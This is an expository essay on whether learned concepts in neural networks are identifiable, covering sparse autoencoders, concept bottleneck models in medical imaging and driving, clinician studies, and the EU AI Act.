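A hospital may already have an accurate X-ray classifier without a concept layer. Its last hidden layer might produce 512 unnamed numbers for each image. Turning the classifier into a concept bottleneck model would require concept labels and produce a different network. Many researchers instead look for concepts in the existing network's activations, the values its units take for each input. Such concepts are reliable only if the training data determine the activations at least partly, and if the method that splits them into concepts gives the same answer each time.

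### What equal predictions determine

The section on finite training introduced classifiers with $p(y \mid x) \propto \exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$, where the representation $f(x)$ is the last hidden layer. If two such classifiers make identical predictions, their representations differ only by a linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) derived this result from the log-odds between classes.

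1. For two classes $A$ and $B$, divide one probability by the other and take the logarithm. The normalizing constant cancels, and because both networks give the same probabilities,

$$\big(g(A) - g(B)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(A) - g'(B)\big)^\top f'(x).$$

2. Do this for $M$ pairs of classes, where $M$ is the number of units in the layer. With the differences between class vectors as the columns of $L$ and $L'$, the equations become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$.
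3. If both matrices are invertible, then $f'(x) = (L L'^{-1})^\top f(x)$. The matrix does not depend on $x$, so one linear map works for all images.

The invertibility requirement is called the diversity condition. Since $K$ classes give at most $K - 1$ independent differences, the network needs at least $M + 1$ classes. A language model easily has enough, because its classes are the tens of thousands of possible next words. A classifier with 15 mutually exclusive diagnoses and 512 units has too few, so its predictions determine at most 14 weighted sums of the units, and the rest of the layer can vary without changing any probability.

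Even when the condition holds, the concepts can be mixed. One network's last layer may contain $h$ and $l$, while another's contains the mixtures $u = h + l$ and $v = h - l$ from the first section, with identical predictions. The set of all weighted sums of the units is the same in both networks, and in this sense the data determine a space. But the predictions do not determine whether the axes of this space should be $h$ and $l$ or $u$ and $v$. They do not determine angles either, because the linear map may stretch one direction more than another.

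Roeder and colleagues compare networks only with each other. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, compare networks with the true concepts, for data in which the log-odds between labels are linear in the latent variables. If the layer has at least as many units as there are independent directions in these log-odds, every optimal network computes a linear function of the latents, apart from a component that does not affect its predictions. With fewer units, the function is generally nonlinear. In that case, a hospital could not expect any weighted sum of the units to equal heart shape.

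To test their theorem on large networks, Roeder and colleagues gave about 2,000 sentences to four published versions of the language model GPT-2. After the best linear alignment, the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, and two networks can use these layers differently and still make the same predictions. Most of the studies described below analyse earlier layers.

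### How sparsity can fix the axes

Suppose each patient has at most one abnormal finding, so at least one of $h$ and $l$ is zero. The true description then has at most one nonzero value per patient, whereas $u$ and $v$ are both nonzero for every patient with a finding. A method that penalizes nonzero values will select $h$ and $l$. Sparsity also allows a layer to represent more concepts than it has units, because each concept can have its own direction, and even a plane contains many directions.

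Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use this preference. An SAE takes the activation vector $r$ of another network and computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W(r - b)\big), \qquad \hat r = Dz + b.$$

The columns of $D$ are directions of length 1, called atoms or features, and the code $z$ contains the amount of each. The standard objective is

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|r - \hat r\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\big],$$

where the second term, the sum of the absolute code values, favours sparse codes. A popular variant, TopK, omits this term and keeps only the $k$ largest values. An SAE might describe 768 activations with 4,096 atoms, of which 40 are active for each input.

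Mathematicians studied the uniqueness of such descriptions long before SAEs, under the name dictionary learning. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2s$, no activation vector has two different codes with at most $s$ nonzero values each. If it did, the difference between the codes would give a linear dependence among at most $2s$ atoms, which is fewer than the spark allows.

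For example, let the atom for an enlarged heart be $(1, 0)$, the atom for fluid in the lungs $(0, 1)$, and the atom for a raised diaphragm $(0.71, 0.71)$. The spark is 3, which is enough if every patient has at most one finding. If patients can have two, the activations $(1, 1)$ could mean either an enlarged heart with fluid in the lungs or a raised diaphragm alone.

The dictionary is usually unknown too. Suppose there are far more than two activations and every patient has two findings. Activations from patients with an enlarged heart and fluid fill one plane, and those from patients with an enlarged heart and a raised diaphragm fill another. Any other dictionary that uses two atoms per patient must produce the same planes. If the spark is greater than 4, these two planes meet only along the line for an enlarged heart, so both dictionaries must have an atom along that line. If an enlarged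 heart always came with fluid, there would be no second plane to separate the two findings.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive this classical result from a more general theorem. Any rival model that fits the data corresponds to a map $\tau$ from the original concept values to the rival's. The map has to pass two tests:

- It must turn the original distribution of concepts into another distribution that the assumptions allow.
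- Combined with some allowed way of generating activations from concepts, it must reproduce the original way.

If only harmless changes pass both tests, the concepts are identifiable up to those changes. For example, in linear independent component analysis with unit-variance sources, at most one of them Gaussian, every invertible linear map passes the second test, but only changes of order and sign also pass the first. For sparse dictionaries with a spark above $2s$, only changes of order and scale pass the second test, even without the first. The theorem also covers activations with added Gaussian noise if the noise covariance is known.

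The theorem simplifies such proofs, but it gives no guarantee for ordinary SAEs, whose training does not enforce the spark condition. The classical result also assumes that every combination of $s$ concepts can occur, and with 40 active atoms out of 4,096, there are more than $10^{96}$ combinations.

The linear ambiguity between classifiers does not change the sparse code. If one network's activations are $r = Dz$ and another's are $Ar$, then $Ar = (AD)z$, so the second network has a different dictionary but the same code. If $A$ is invertible, the dictionaries also have the same spark. Zhou and Klindt prove a related result for trained classifiers. If the latents are sparse and the directions that affect the labels satisfy the spark condition, the latents can be recovered from the last layer, even when they outnumber those directions.

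They also give conditions under which single units match single concepts without an SAE. The latents must be non-negative and exponentially distributed within each class, and the layer must have exactly one unit per latent, with non-negative activations. Training must also minimise the average squared activation for a given variance. To see why this favours single concepts, let $h$ and $l$ be independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1.

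| Unit | Variance | Mean | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(h + l)/\sqrt 2$ | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| $(h - l)/\sqrt 2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last unit has the lowest average square, but it would have to take negative values. Of the other two, the unit for the heart alone has the lower average square. In simulations, networks with non-negative outputs slowly came to represent one latent per unit, while networks with unrestricted outputs recovered the latents only up to a linear mixing. A real layer is unlikely to have exactly as many units as there are concepts.

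### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much an SAE depends on its random starting point. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They gave both SAEs the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

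Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the older $\|z\|_1$ penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the $\|z\|_1$ penalty had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

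Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of this feature predicted when it would be active with a score of 0.865, above the average of 0.72. Yet its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An analyst who trains a single SAE will therefore probably miss some interpretable features.

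Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the training objective. If they are right, the best dictionary could still be unique even though the SAEs fail to find it. They recommend treating the features as one useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume the activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atoms, with at most $K$ active at once. If the atoms are distinct enough and the inputs sufficiently varied, any dictionary with fewer atoms that describes the activations exactly must use at least $2K$ of its atoms for some inputs. They also prove that, with suitable sparsity and data, a dictionary with too few atoms still approximately recovers the most common ones, so SAEs of different sizes should share many features.

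Tests of this prediction used two large models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly zero and at most 15%.

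These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who studied other models and compared SAEs of equal size. In their data too, the most frequently active features tended to appear with every seed. If common features are the stable ones, an SAE trained on X-rays would be less reliable for rare findings, which may matter most to a doctor.

### Four conditions for a stable autoencoder

A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Their proof constructs a dictionary with four atoms in one plane, for example

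$$(1, 0), \quad (0, 1), \quad (0.89, 0.45), \quad (0.45, 0.89).$$

The activations $(1, 1)$ equal both the sum of the first two atoms and 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes reconstruct the activations exactly with two nonzero values, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries could still assign different concepts to the same patient.

The spark condition rules out such exact ambiguity, but it is too weak for SAEs, which reconstruct activations only approximately. Two almost parallel atoms count as independent, yet a small error is enough to confuse them. Nelson and colleagues therefore require four things:

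- The reconstruction error is small.
- The data cover the space of activations densely enough.
- Atoms that appear in the same input, or in any two inputs taken together, are sufficiently distinct.
- The combinations of active atoms vary enough to separate each atom from the others.

To make the requirement on distinct atoms precise, let $S$ be the set of atoms active in at least one of two inputs, and $D_S$ the matrix of these atoms. For every code $z$ on $S$,

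$$(1 - \delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|D_S z\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|z\|^2.$$

For two atoms with cosine similarity $c$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $|c|$. The classical restricted isometry property requires the inequality for every set of atoms of a given size, whereas this version requires it only for sets that occur in the data. Under these conditions, two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes up to order and sign, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

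After the paper was accepted, the researchers began checking the proof with Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and found that their original diversity assumption was too weak. The corrected assumption requires the code values for each observed combination of atoms to fill a region of nonzero volume. The Lean check covers a version of the argument that leaves out probabilities.

They also propose three changes to the TopK SAE. Codes may take negative values, so that one atom can represent both a property and its opposite. A penalty discourages similar atoms from being active together. The encoder refines its code in five steps instead of computing it in one. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. Overlap is computed after matching the features of two runs. It is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least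 one, averaged over inputs.

| SAE | Synthetic data: error | Synthetic data: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| Negative codes allowed | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| Plus penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| Plus five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

The full method is almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, which really are sparse sums of atoms. On Pythia, allowing negative codes gave the highest overlap, and the five-step encoder gave the lowest error but also the lowest overlap. On activations from a vision model, the penalty raised the overlap from TopK's 0.519 to 0.585, and the five-step encoder reduced it to 0.356. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle. The theorem also guarantees agreement when the error is zero, and the errors on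 real activations are far from zero.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder and solve a separate optimization problem for each input throughout training. In their synthetic tests with 768 activations, a TopK SAE recovered the true atoms with an average similarity of 0.98 when there were 3,072 of them, but only 0.23 when there were 9,216. Their method recovered the atoms almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average for six kinds of SAE, and its codes were 35.9% more consistent.

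### Conditions one can check

| Condition | What one can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Enough different classes | Whether the differences between class vectors span the last layer | Whether a rival network gives exactly the same predictions |
| Small reconstruction error | The average error on new inputs | A limit that holds for almost every input, as the theorem requires |
| Distinct atoms | The similarity of atoms active in sampled inputs | The worst case over all pairs of inputs |
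| Varied combinations | How often two atoms occur together or separately | The spread of code values within each combination |

Checking the spark directly is impractical, because showing that it exceeds 80 in a dictionary of 4,096 atoms would require examining more than $10^{169}$ sets of atoms. Nelson and colleagues instead measure how distinct the atoms are. They take the 80 atoms with the largest values for an input and average the squared deviations from 1 of the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$. Perpendicular atoms would score zero, and random directions in 768 dimensions would score about $79/768 = 0.10$. On Pythia, the TopK SAE scored 0.183 and the version with the penalty scored 0.114, so the penalty made the atoms almost as distinct as random directions. However, this score is an average, whereas $\delta$ in the theorem depends on the worst case.

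The spread of code values is even harder to check. Most combinations of 40 active atoms probably occur only once in the data, and one example does not show how the values vary. Low reconstruction error does not prove that the network builds its activations from sparse sums. Paulo and Belrose mention evidence that some features are irreducibly nonlinear. If so, different SAEs may approximate the same curved structure with different sets of directions.

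### Reproducible features and intended concepts

In the synthetic tests of Choi and colleagues, consistency between seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the true atoms (0.90) and the true codes (0.99) across methods and settings. But the data came from a sparse dictionary whose atoms were active independently of each other, whereas medical findings often occur together.

Suppose a classifier's activations encode both an enlarged heart and the use of a portable scanner, and that in the hospital's data the two always occur together and with the same relative strength. A single atom for the combination can represent each of these images with one nonzero value, while separate atoms would need two. Every successful training run would therefore learn the combined atom. A doctor looking at the images with the highest values would see enlarged hearts and might name the feature "enlarged heart".

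Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues make the same distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a survey of 138 studies of language models. They write that when features recur across SAEs, "recurrence alone does not validate their meaning". They recommend treating a feature's name as a hypothesis and testing it on difficult counterexamples. For a feature named "enlarged heart", these could include portable scans of normal hearts. Scores for how well a description fits a feature are not enough, because some studies found similar average scores for SAEs trained on networks with random weights and SAEs trained on trained networks.

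A feature can be inactive even when its concept is present, because a more specialized feature can take over some of the cases it would otherwise represent, a problem called absorption. In a language model, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive for "lion" because another feature represents that word. Similarly, a feature for an enlarged heart might stay inactive in patients whose heart has a distinctive shape that another feature represents.

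The survey also reports that simpler methods sometimes work better than SAEs when the concept is known in advance. In a test of controlling the language in which a model answers, directions calculated from the original activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for directions calculated from SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues still consider SAEs useful for exploration, when nobody yet knows which concepts to look for.

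Even a correctly named feature may play no part in the network's predictions. Researchers test this by changing the feature's value and observing the output. If they replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, they also remove everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The survey therefore describes a change that keeps the reconstruction error in place:

$$r' = r + D(z' - z).$$

Changing a feature can alter a network's output even if the network does not use that feature on real inputs. Suppose one unit tracks heart size but has no effect on the diagnosis, and another affects the diagnosis but is zero for all ordinary images. A feature whose direction includes both units will correlate with heart size because of the first, and raising its value will change the diagnosis because of the second, which plays no part in diagnosing real patients.

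## Why identified concepts matter in medicine and driving

Suppose that a patient's true risk score is $2h$, where $h$ is heart size, and that lung opacity $l$ (how white the lungs look on the X-ray) has no effect on it. A model learns the concepts

$$c_1 = \frac{h + l}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{h - l}{\sqrt 2}$$

and gives each a weight of $\sqrt 2$. The weighted sum is exactly $2h$, so the score is correct for every patient.

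For a patient with $h = l = 1$, the model shows $c_1 = 1.41$, $c_2 = 0$ and a score of 2. A doctor has seen traversals in which the lungs grew whiter as $c_1$ rose, so she reads $c_1$ as lung opacity. She believes the opacity in this image comes from poor exposure, so she sets $c_1$ to 0. The score drops to 0, although it should stay at 2. To remove the opacity correctly, she would have to set both concepts to 0.71, but she cannot tell that from the display.

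Accuracy tests cannot reveal this problem, even with images from other hospitals, because the score equals $2h$ for all values of $h$ and $l$. The mixed concepts do harm only when someone reads or changes them, but hospitals would want a concept-based predictor so that people can read or change its concepts.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of a black box can only approximate it. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

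Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Many problems have a large set of different models that predict about equally well, and such a set is likely to contain an interpretable one. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use, at predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again.

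Age and the number of earlier offences have a fixed meaning before training starts, but an X-ray model learns its variables during training. The set of equally accurate models then includes both the one with $h$ and $l$ and the one with $c_1$ and $c_2$. Both have two concepts and a linear rule, so a preference for simple formulas doesn't reliably select the right one. Here the true concepts need only one nonzero weight, but if the score were $h + l$, the mixed concepts would give the simpler formula.

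A model with unidentified concepts may only appear interpretable. Parisini and colleagues make this point about leakage with an example from cancer diagnosis. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, so a variable named "grade" may also contain information about stage. But doctors assess them separately and use both to choose a treatment, so a grade value that partly reflects stage could mislead them.

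The objection adds a condition to Rudin's argument rather than refuting it, since she wants models whose reasoning people can follow. Chen, Bei and Rudin worked on the problem in 2020, when they introduced concept whitening. The method removes the correlations between the variables in a layer, then applies a rotation that aligns each axis with one concept. It chooses the rotation using example images of each concept, which supply the information that the prediction task lacks.

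Recent medical results mostly support Rudin on accuracy. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports that a model that classifies colon growths through 62 clinical concepts reached a macro F1 of 95.2%, comparable to a black-box version. But a model trained on images and text guided the alignment of those concepts, so their meaning depends partly on how well that model works for colonoscopy.

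### What happens when clinicians use the concepts

Most studies of concept corrections simulate the doctor. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong concept prediction with the true value, which raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The simulation assumes that the doctor spots every wrong prediction and corrects it properly, so a real doctor's corrections would probably raise the AUC less.

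For *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each. Every image showed either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion based on 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and the clinicians could change any concept with a slider.

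Seven of the twelve did so, making 93 changes in total. Clinicians who used the sliders were right in 78.6% of cases and those who did not in 78.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Most of the changes improved or maintained the accuracy of the concept values, but most did not improve the model's diagnosis, and only 14 altered it at all. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than the clinicians did.

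With twelve participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The clinicians also chose whether to use the sliders, and nobody in the study diagnosed the images without the model. As a group, the clinicians were right more often than the model, which was correct on 70% of these images, but they might have done as well without it.

In a second experiment, 104 lay participants played blackjack with advice from a model. Those who saw the model's concepts, such as the sum of their cards, chose the right move more often than those who saw only its advice (p = 0.042). With the more accurate model, for example, their accuracy was 91.0% compared with 84.6%. Letting participants change the concepts did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Showing the sum of the cards may have helped because it has one definition that every player can check, unlike "scale" on a skin lesion.

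Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest clinical test of a concept bottleneck in these years, using ultrasound scans of fetal growth. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, they trained a model on 9,352 images from 17 Danish hospitals. The model outlines the anatomy, then scores concepts such as symmetry and magnification to judge whether an image is good enough for measurements. They tested it on 100 new video recordings from two hospitals.

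| Question | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model's choice of image as good as the operator's? | 36 expert clinicians, unaware of the source | Equal in 52.6% of ratings, operator's better in 24.5%, model's better in 22.8% |
| Are the concept explanations correct? | Two experts, 120 images | Yes in 74.2% of cases |
| Are they useful? | Clinicians from six hospitals | Yes in 75.0% of cases |

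The model chose images about as well as the operators did, but about a quarter of its explanations did not match the experts' judgment. A correct choice does not guarantee a correct explanation, even in a model trained with concept labels. Bashir and colleagues did not test whether clinicians take better scans after receiving the explanations.

Other checks are much weaker. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), two radiologists looked at heat maps for each concept and agreed that the maps highlighted the right regions. In another test, the researchers set high-scoring concepts to zero, and the AUC for diagnosis fell from 86.7% to 70.2%. They present this as a test of faithfulness. It shows that the diagnosis depends on the concept variables, but the model with $c_1$ and $c_2$ would also pass, because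 setting either variable to zero changes its score.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists from eight UK institutions staged lung cancers with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations, including concept-based ones, made them more willing to adopt the system. Because the system was simulated, the study can show how explanations affect acceptance, but not whether a real model's concepts justify it.

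A 2026 review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, suggests that such gaps are common. It found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, but only six of these were concept-based. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 reported an improvement and four reported no effect.

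Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, researchers deliberately chose cases that the system got wrong, and clinicians followed the system in 86% of them. A plausible explanation, such as a wrongly named concept, can make a wrong answer more convincing.

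### Images from elsewhere and unwanted cues

Concepts should be most useful when a model moves to a new hospital, because staff could notice when a familiar concept's values stop making sense. There is little evidence on this. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* cites earlier models that predict radiological findings along with malignancy. Their AUC was about 0.992 on a public dataset and 0.923 on data from an independent institution. These figures are for malignancy, so the accuracy of the predicted findings could have fallen by more or less. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that correcting concepts does not consistently help when the images come from a different source than the training data.

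Concept predictions can be weak even when the hospital stays the same. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), the concept predictor had an average AUC of only 0.80 over 11 concepts. *ReCAP* (2026), which studies models that acquire concepts one at a time, found that a correct diagnosis does not imply a reliable explanation. Its training method accounts for errors in the concept predictions, which made explanations shorter and more reliable without reducing accuracy.

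The endoscopy study *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* shows how concepts can help find a fault. It applied two methods to the same trained network. Concept relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network's internal units, suggested that the network treated the presence of a medical instrument as a sign of a normal image. TCAV, which measures how a class score changes along a concept's direction, found the instrument irrelevant to the "normal" class.

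The researchers then pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly, from 0.949 to 0.967. The network did use the instrument, at least in the altered images. If the researchers had relied on TCAV alone, they might have missed a cue that hides disease. The test with edited images was decisive because it changed the input in a known way and did not assume that either method had found the right concept.

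### Pedestrians and red lights

A car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A model that learns only from the correct driving action can confuse the two without making any errors in training. Bortolotti and colleagues cite this example from rsbench, a 2024 benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts by Bortolotti and others. Its driving tasks include BDD-OIA and a synthetic counterpart. BDD-OIA has about 23,000 dashcam images with labels for four actions and 21 concepts.

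Even in a small version of the task, a model can predict the right action from the wrong concepts in many ways. Let $p$ and $r$ record whether there is a pedestrian and a red light, and let the rule be "stop if $p$ or $r$". The concept extractor sees the whole scene. It must identify an empty road with a green light correctly, or the car would stop unnecessarily. For each of the other three situations, it can output a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will stop. This gives $3^3 = 27$ extractors with perfect driving labels, of which only one always identifies both concepts correctly.

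Marconato and colleagues explained why this matters in their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts. An ambulance might use the same concepts with a different rule, which lets it pass a red light in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians. An extractor that labels a pedestrian as a red light would then send the ambulance towards the pedestrian. Of the 27 extractors, 15 do this in at least one situation. Training does not choose among the 27 at random, so 15 in 27 is not the probability of getting such an extractor, but the ordinary driving data give no reason to prefer the other 12.

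Labels for pedestrians alone would leave four extractors. All four lead to the right decision in an emergency, although three sometimes misidentify the traffic light. A designer who knows how the concepts will be used can therefore focus annotation on the ones that matter for that use. Without such labels, an ensemble such as BEARS could at least show that the two concepts are uncertain.

These results come from benchmarks and from models that learn concepts mainly through driving labels. They don't show that cars on the road have this fault. A developer who trains a separate pedestrian detector on labelled images avoids this particular confusion, but the risk returns when engineers train the detector and the driving policy together and give the detector's labels little weight.

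### Testing concepts by swapping detectors

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) look for such faults by training several bottleneck models with the same list of concepts, then connecting one model's concept detector to another's classification layer (the "head"). If "red" means red in both models, the combination should still work.

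Connecting the head of the model from the start of this section to a detector that reports the true $h$ and $l$ would reveal the model's error. The head computes $\sqrt 2\,c_1 + \sqrt 2\,c_2$, so the score for the patient with $h = l = 1$ would be 2.83 instead of 2.

The researchers used synthetic images of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, and varied $\lambda$, the weight on the concept labels in joint training.

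| $\lambda$ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Concept values that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, the model classifies almost every image correctly, but its concepts don't work with any other head. Each image has one shape, colour, size and position, so four of the ten concepts are present. A detector that always output "absent" would match 60% of the labels, which is more than the trained detectors in the last two rows match.

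As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train one detector with five heads at once and switch off a random fifth of the concepts for each head. This reduces the training benefit of a code that only one head can use. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it raised accuracy with another model's head from 26.1% to 48.6%. But only 62.3% of the concept values matched the labels, so most of the problem remained.

With full concept labels on photographs of 200 bird species, swapping lowered the accuracy of the ordinary joint models by only half a percentage point, and 95.7% of the concept values were correct. Individual predictions could still be unreliable. For one bird, five detectors gave probabilities between 0.02 and 0.99 that its legs were grey, and the model named the wrong species. A doctor would benefit from seeing such disagreement, which isn't visible in the average accuracy.

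A swap reveals only differences between models. If every bird with visible wings in the training data appears against a blue sky, all the detectors may learn to recognize the sky instead of wings, and their heads will remain interchangeable. The study contains no medical or driving data, so how well the test works in those fields is unknown.

### Identified variables without a clinical name

A doctor may not be able to use even a perfectly identified variable. The theorems are about recovering the factors that generated the data, and clinical concepts were not developed to match those factors. Radiologists, for example, often judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. In adults, a ratio above about 0.5 suggests an enlarged heart. If the generating factors are the two widths, no single learned variable will correspond to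 the ratio.

Changes of unit and zero point, which the theorems treat as harmless, can also cause errors here. A heart 16 cm wide in a chest 30 cm wide gives a ratio of 0.53. A model that has identified both widths up to unit and zero point might report them as $(16 - 14)/2 = 1$ and $(30 - 28)/4 = 0.5$. The ratio of these values is 2, which is meaningless. To compute the correct ratio, the hospital first needs measured widths from a few images to convert the model's values back to centimetres.

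Other identified variables may have no name, such as a lung texture that predicts disease but that radiologists have never described. A doctor can't tell whether its value is right for a given patient, so she can't correct it. Identification is still of some use, because if every training run finds the same texture variable, researchers can study it, compare it with tissue samples and perhaps name it.

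This is why Marconato, Passerini and Teso define alignment relative to a particular person's concepts, so part of the problem calls for experiments with people rather than mathematics. Familiar concept names may not be enough either. In Furby and colleagues' study, two dermatologists chose the concepts, but making the concept values more accurate mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses.

### The case for testing outcomes instead

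Some researchers think this effort is misplaced. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that thorough validation is "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". The philosopher Alex John London had similarly pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective.

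The study by Nicolson and colleagues supports this view. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and an explanation that compared parts of the image with training examples. Their mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction. Adding the explanation reduced it only to 14.3, which was not a significant change, and some participants did worse with it. The model alone had an error of 9.4 days. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons included in Ud Din and colleagues' review, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions and to 88.5% with heat maps added, again without a significant gain from the explanation. However, neither study used named concepts, and the clinicians had not trained for the ultrasound task.

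Hospitals can also study outcomes on a larger scale than explanation studies do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an approved tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%.

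But the falling rate of rejection could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the tool or that they had stopped checking it. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not found, neither a radiologist nor the tool found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Validation can also miss failures that arise only in situations it doesn't test. A driving test without emergencies would never reveal that a model confuses pedestrians with red lights. If a failure does not occur in $n$ independent test cases, the data show with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

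Good validation may well be enough for a tool that only gives a score, and mixed concepts inside it harm nobody. Once doctors can change the concepts, the predictions after a change need validation too. Such a trial would quickly find the error in the model with $c_1$ and $c_2$, but it would have to cover every concept and combination of concepts that doctors might change. An identified model would make many of those tests unnecessary.

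Of the 387 studies counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, only 17 evaluated their explanations rather than just presenting them, and validation at other hospitals was also uncommon.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software because it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with complete, correct and clear instructions. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy and robustness.

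These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

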